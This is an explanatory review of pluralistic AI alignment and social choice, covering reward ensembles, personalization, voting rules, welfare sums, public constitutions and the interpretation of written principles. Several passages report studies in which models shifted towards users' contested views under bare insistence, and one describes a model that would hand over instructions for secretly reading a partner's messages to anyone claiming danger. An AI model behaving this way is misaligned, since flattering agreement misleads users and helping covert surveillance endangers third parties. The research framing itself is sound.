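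An ensemble could also include a member with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the limit is loose. If the error starts at 0.01, one version of the guarantee allows the typical gap to grow from 10 percentage points to 60. A developer should therefore measure the effect of removing a member.

Once the policies exist, the system can show answers from all of them (Overton pluralism), let users pick one policy (steerable pluralism), or choose one at random according to the weights (distributional pluralism). On highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer may be safer than any of the policies' answers.

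### Fitting a model to each person

Personalization goes further and treats each user as having a separate reward function. Few people give enough feedback to train one from scratch. According to Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey of social choice and alignment, one approach is to share a small set of reward components among all users and estimate only the weights for each person:

r_user(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

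A few comparisons may then be enough to learn that someone puts a high weight on brevity and a low one on warmth.

Users can also state what they want, but models follow some requests more closely than others. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models which values to express and how strongly. Some values were easier to strengthen or weaken than others, and when the researchers asked for several at once, a strong one tended to dominate. The results were also hard to measure. When several AI judges scored how far each text supported or opposed a value, they disagreed on 48% of texts about whether the text supported or opposed it. Having the judges rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%.

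A model can also give the expected answers without following the values behind them. In one domain, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found similar accuracy among models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's way of making decisions. Test cases therefore need to include questions where a superficially similar set of values would lead to a different answer.

### Measuring pluralism

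Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026 and argue that each kind of pluralism needs its own evidence. A test of Overton pluralism should check whether the response covers views that people actually hold, since a model can produce many different answers and still miss them. A test of steerable pluralism should check whether the answer fits the requested perspective, because a model may respond to a group's name with a stereotype. A test of distributional pluralism should check whether the model gives each answer in the same proportion as the target population.

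A model can correctly predict the overall share for an option and still be seriously wrong about each group. In one example, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% and 80% instead still gets the overall share of 50% right. So a developer who wants to serve the groups separately has to test the model on each one.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make a more basic objection to judging pluralism by the whole set of a model's outputs. Suppose half of an assistant's users say that voting should be compulsory, half say that it shouldn't, and the assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers as a whole match the population perfectly, but no user hears any reason against their own view, and only someone who could read everyone's conversations would see the variety.

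Raters often reward agreement, and training then reinforces it. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that a model acknowledge the limits of any one view and point out conflicts between values instead of smoothing them over. They also want it to change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence, and not because the user insists. They call this last behaviour "repair" and propose a score for it.

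The researchers tested the score on 198 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. On questions of contested values, both models often moved towards the user's view without a good reason. The samples are small, and newer models may behave differently. Someone also has to decide which reasons count as good, and the researchers acknowledge that this is open to dispute. A developer can avoid part of that difficulty by challenging the same answer in two ways, once with a new argument and once with bare insistence. If insistence changes the answer as often as the new argument does, the model is responding to pressure.

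Agreement is sometimes appropriate. A user who asks for a Catholic reading of a moral question wants an answer from within that tradition. Agreement becomes a problem when the assistant infers a perspective from a passing opinion and adopts it without telling the user.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that demographic groups are a poor guide to people's values. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and the survey of 1,095 raters described earlier found only modest agreement within groups. A model that adjusts its answers to a user's age or ethnicity will therefore often be wrong about what the user wants, and the user may find the assumption insulting. Developers can avoid this by grouping raters by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, or by asking users what they want. They still need demographic data to check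 which groups a change leaves worse off, a use that Wu and Bodhwani defend.

Personalization can also reinforce what people already believe. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble partly for this reason, since a handful of shared policies can't match every individual's views. But a user could still always choose the one closest to their own. A more reliable safeguard is to let the system adapt its examples, tone and level of detail to the user, but keep the facts and the main opposing arguments the same for everyone. The drawback is that some users will find the opposing arguments unwelcome or irrelevant.

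Distributional answers can also reproduce prejudice. If 10% of a population would answer a question with a slur, a model that matched the population would produce 100,000 slurs in a million answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers, but someone then has to define the window, and the output no longer matches the population. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a chatbot, but removing the prejudice would make the model's predictions wrong for a researcher who uses it to predict survey results.

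Overton responses have a related weakness. If a model presents a fringe claim next to a well-supported one, readers may think the evidence is evenly balanced. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each answer has, although they note that language models have struggled to do this accurately.

### Which option suits which disagreement

| Kind of disagreement | Suitable option | What the developer should check |
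|---|---|---|
| Tastes that affect only the user, such as length or tone | Settings or personalization | Users can see and change what the system has inferred about them |
| A contested question of values on which the user wants advice | One response with several views | People actually hold the views, and the response doesn't exaggerate their support |
| A request for a particular tradition or school of thought | A steerable model | People who hold that perspective recognize it in the answers |
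| Creative work with many good answers | Random choice from a reward ensemble | Every member stays within the limit on harm |
| Predicting a population's opinions | A distributional model | The shares match within groups as well as overall |
| One decision that applies to everyone, such as who receives a kidney | One policy with a welfare floor, or training for the worst-off group | The groups' welfare is on a comparable scale |
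| Harm to people other than the user | One shared limit, with personal settings only inside it | The people at risk have a say, whether or not they use the system |

A single request can fall under several rows. In the painkiller example, users can reasonably choose how long the answer is and how gently it is worded. The recommended daily limit is a fact, so it should be the same for everyone. The decision whether to state the dangerous dose affects people other than the user, so it can't be left to a personal setting.

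## Limits on what rater votes should decide

In the earlier example, a user wants to read a partner's messages in secret, and personal settings couldn't protect the partner. Response X explains how to read the messages, and response Y explains how to talk about mistrust instead. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters prefer X, and that some partners of users who ask this are planning to leave a violent home and would be in danger if discovered, but none of these partners is a rater. Majority voting, Borda scores and maximal lotteries all pick X, because with only two responses they all follow the majority. A better voting rule can't fix this, since the votes don't reflect the danger to the partners.

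### Three decisions before the first vote

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) divides the design of any such vote into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. Driving faster saves the occupants time, but the extra pollution affects everyone else. Mersky and Samaras, whom Baum cites, found that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency per mile by 13%. People outside the car have no standing, so their preferences don't affect its speed. A developer who trains only on hired raters' opinions likewise gives no standing to anyone else. Recruiting a more varied group helps, but some people can't take part. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15,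 and future generations can't answer a survey. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people could represent small children and animals, but someone would then have to choose the representatives.

The way preferences are measured can change the result even when the raters stay the same. A rater might sincerely choose X when asked which reply they would like to receive, and Y when asked which reply an assistant should give to strangers. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from this person's driving would speed, while one that learned from their answers to a questionnaire would save energy. People's answers about the future vary even more. In 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, the rates ran from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worth nothing.

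Aggregating preferences is also difficult when people hold values they refuse to trade off. One person may think nobody should ever secretly read another adult's messages, while another thinks an assistant should never withhold information from an adult. A developer who records both views as infinitely strong can't add them up. Capping their strength makes addition possible but misrepresents what both people believe.

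A vote can't settle these matters from scratch, because even a vote on who may vote requires someone to choose the voters first. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers can't simply "let the AI figure it out", and that this weakens the case for basing an AI system's ethics on society's views. But a designer who writes the rules alone must also decide whose interests matter, so Baum's argument is a stronger objection to treating a vote as neutral than to voting itself.

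### Choosing the voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues point out that pooling ratings already applies a voting rule, though few people realize it. Choosing the rule deliberately lets others examine and criticize it. The researchers also expect input from a broader group to make the system fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. They warn that ad hoc methods could marginalize whole groups and create conflict between them.

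Their ideal electorate is everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it. That changes the result in the messages case. If each of the 100 users has one partner and every partner prefers Y, then Y wins 120–80.

This depends on there being many partners. If thousands of people want to know where a witness in hiding lives, giving the witness one vote would not change the result. Equal votes protect people at risk only if there are enough of them or enough others vote with them.

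Conitzer and colleagues question whether AI developers should always respect anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots, because some evaluators have more experience than others. Without that requirement, votes could count unequally, and a developer could give the witness a veto. But the developer would grant the veto because the witness could die, and would have to recognize that risk before counting any votes.

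### Adding up welfare

Economists in the tradition of John Harsanyi would object that a vote doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. They would count the partner's welfare even if nobody asked the partner's opinion, and would treat ratings only as evidence about welfare.

The technical case rests on a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its assumptions before criticizing the way researchers use it. Each person and the AI system must rank gambles by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Everyone must also agree on those probabilities. Finally, if every person prefers one gamble to another, so must the system. The system's utility for an outcome x then has to be

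U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utilities and the weights w are the same for every outcome. The sum arises because expected utility is linear. A gamble with equal chances of two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs for each person and for the system, and only a weighted sum keeps the two in step across all gambles.

Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal. Suppose someone chooses a policy without knowing which of the n people they will be. If they have a 1/n chance of being each one, the policy that maximizes their own expected utility also maximizes average utility.

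As with any sum of ratings, equal weights are meaningful only if the utilities share a unit, though they don't need a common zero. In the messages case, the choice of unit can determine whether X or Y has the higher total. Users' average rating was 7.4 with X for everyone and 5.8 with Y for everyone, so X has the higher total if the average loss to a partner is below 1.6. Suppose X leads to violence against 5% of partners and doesn't harm the others. If the developer measures the loss on the same 0-to-10 scale, no partner can lose more than 10 points, so the average loss is at most 0.5 and X has the higher total. If the developer instead judges an assault to be 100 times as bad as a reply that is one point worse, the average loss is 5 and Y has the higher total.

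Weighing one person's interests against another's is not always difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one person's severe illness should outweigh another's inconvenience of wearing a mask. But they argue that utility theory doesn't supply this comparison, so anyone who makes it needs a further moral argument.

A sum can also favour X after an honest comparison. If only 1% of partners are assaulted, the average loss is 1 and users' small gains outweigh it. Many would think it matters that the people who benefit from X are not the ones who face the violence, even though a defender of the sum may reply that societies accept similar risks by allowing driving.

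*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants who didn't know their own position, and so chose from behind a "veil of ignorance", were more likely to choose principles that prioritize the worst-off than participants who did know. Concern for fairness, rather than attitudes to risk, explained the difference. The experiments can't refute Harsanyi's argument, because it concerns what a rational person should choose, but they do show that a developer can't assume the public would reach his answer by the same reasoning.

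### Fair treatment of people's claims

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) ask what a developer could justify to each person the system affects. They argue that two common alignment goals, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved. They also argue that the usual justification for these goals is the wrong kind, because it isn't addressed to the people who bear the consequences. They would instead align AI systems with principles that come from a fair process.

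In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel argued that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. The process therefore doesn't have to discover the correct moral theory.

In the messages case, the user has a claim to useful help and the partner has a claim not to be watched in secret. A principle against secretly monitoring another adult still leaves the user ways to deal with mistrust, so a developer could plausibly justify it to both people. The opposite principle is much harder to justify to the partner. Telling the partner that 80 raters, or even 99, liked response X gives them no reason to accept the danger.

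This account explains better than a vote or a sum why the partner's protection shouldn't depend on numbers, but the fair process is hard to specify. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same problem when it asks who should choose the rules that settle each party's claims, and favours principles that people endorse after fair public deliberation. Someone still has to make Baum's three decisions about whom to invite, how to record their views and what to do if they disagree, although everyone involved now has to give reasons as well as votes.

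### Standards for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying people's preferences is the wrong goal, even if a developer could measure and combine those preferences perfectly. In their view, people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and those preferences change with time and context. They still consider preferences useful evidence of what people value.

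Ratings also don't usually record what raters want for themselves. A rater who picks the more harmless response applies a standard the developer supplied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think RLHF already teaches models the norms of a role, although the people who use it describe it as learning preferences. They would make these norms explicit by having people negotiate standards for each kind of system. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it is unsure what a user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and avoid endangering other people.

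They illustrate the difference with a model that can write copyrighted short stories. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy it, most may say yes, and counting their answers is a sensible way to measure enjoyment. Whether the model should write the stories is a separate question, and copyright holders might deserve a veto. Likewise, the 80 votes for X may show that people would find it useful, but a good assistant still shouldn't help one person endanger another.

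The obvious objection is that people disagree about what a good assistant does. Some of the 80 raters may sincerely believe that it should answer any question from an adult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that groups that disagree can use separate systems where those systems have little effect on outsiders. Where a system could harm outsiders, they argue, agreeing on minimum safety standards should be easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome. They add that if people haven't reached an agreement, developers could use the norms that those people would hypothetically agree on.

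The reply about minimum standards is persuasive here, since many people who disagree about an assistant's tone could still accept a rule against helping stalkers. Hypothetical agreement is a weaker basis because somebody has to predict what the partner would accept, and if the developer makes that prediction, the partner has no more say than before.

### Boundaries that companies write

Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree, so companies set many of the limits themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec is a prominent example. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and with human oversight.

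A boundary of this kind could rule out X no matter how many raters preferred it. It can protect the partner immediately, which public deliberation cannot do. But the partner has no vote on the boundary either, and depends on the company to notice and correct a bad one.

### Principles from the public

Two companies have asked the public to help. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a language model. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. According to the project's report, *Collective Constitutional AI*, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it by the method described earlier. About half of the ideas in this constitution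 overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

The votes showed two groups with different opinions, so the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. Polis measures this by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose the groups make up 80% and 20% of participants. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 20% in the smaller has 80% support overall, but its score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher. Even a list of written principles therefore depends on a voting rule. This rule protects a minority among the participants but not people who weren't invited.

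OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey, conducted before *CoVal*, that used concrete cases instead of proposed rules. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to cover a range of realistic opinions. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

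OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns and tested possible amendments. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Company staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were least likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules.

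The 80% figure is encouraging, but it measures agreement with an AI model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model could interpret the document differently. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals or ask them to consider wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. Those effects matter because a reply that looks harmless in one conversation may endanger people outside it when millions can ask for it.

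People's answers about rules can also contradict their answers about cases. The same person may support the rule "respect other people's privacy" and still rank X first when imagining an unfaithful partner. A developer who asks about both can find such conflicts and go back to the participants. In both exercises, the company kept the final decision on how to use the answers.

### Interpreting written principles

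Suppose the public and the company agree that an assistant should respect privacy and help people protect themselves from violence. A user says their partner has threatened them and asks how to read the partner's messages to find out whether an attack is coming. The two principles favour different replies. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values, from social aggregation, which deals with differences between people. Public consultation is a form of social aggregation, so whoever applies the principles still has to do the moral aggregation.

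Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites research finding that in a substantial share of preference data the principles either conflict or don't favour any response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters in this position to judges who have to apply an ambiguous law. But raters' decisions usually go unexamined, whereas judges publish their reasons. The paper measures how raters implicitly rank principles in Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, and warns of "alignment-washing", in which a list of good principles creates a false impression of ethical compliance.

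Listing near-identical principles gives them extra weight, as it does with objectives. If an AI grader applies one randomly chosen principle to each comparison, as in *Constitutional AI*, and the list has four versions of "don't discriminate" but only one of "respect privacy", the grader will on average apply the first principle four times as often as the second.

Checking a fixed set of responses may not reveal how a model interprets its principles. Razeghi shows that such an audit can miss failures when those responses differ from the ones the model gives in use. For example, the audit might contain only outright refusals and full instructions for reading a partner's messages. If the deployed model refuses at first but gives the instructions to anyone who claims to be in danger, the audit will miss this failure. Auditors therefore need to test what the model itself writes, including its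 replies to people who lie about their reasons. This matters more under the October 2026 Model Spec, which dropped much of its detailed style guidance and relies more on the model's judgment in cases its instructions don't cover.

### Legitimacy and expertise

Votes can be good evidence about facts when raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, that figure falls to about 2%. Most raters know little about how often a discovered message leads to violence, so their votes are poor evidence about it, and a specialist in domestic abuse would probably be a better guide. As Baum points out, nobody can test whether a crowd's decisions are good by asking the same crowd. The developer therefore needs a standard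 that doesn't come from the vote.

But the specialist, like the pharmacist in the painkiller example, has no special authority to decide how much danger is acceptable. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what losses. A specialist can estimate the losses, but deciding who should bear them takes a process that those people have reason to accept.

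That process may not have to involve the public in training. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* compares AI developers with public health officials and car designers, who make contested decisions without being elected. People generally accept these decisions if the decision-makers work under the oversight of democratic institutions and give reasons that others can challenge. On this view, a developer should spend less effort collecting the public's ratings and more effort making the system answerable to the people it affects.

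This approach is better than a rater vote for harm to third parties, but it has a gap in the messages case. The partner never sees the conversation, so they can't ask for reasons or appeal. Others have to be able to object on the partner's behalf, such as organizations that support abuse survivors and a regulator with access to samples of the model's answers. The developer would need to consult them before choosing the limit, publish its reasons, and reconsider when they report harm.

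Within these limits, rater votes are a reasonable way to settle how long a reply should be, how warm it should sound, or which of several safe suggestions should come first. On such questions the raters resemble the people affected, and a mistake does little harm. Even if all 100 raters agree, they have much less authority to accept a danger on someone else's behalf.
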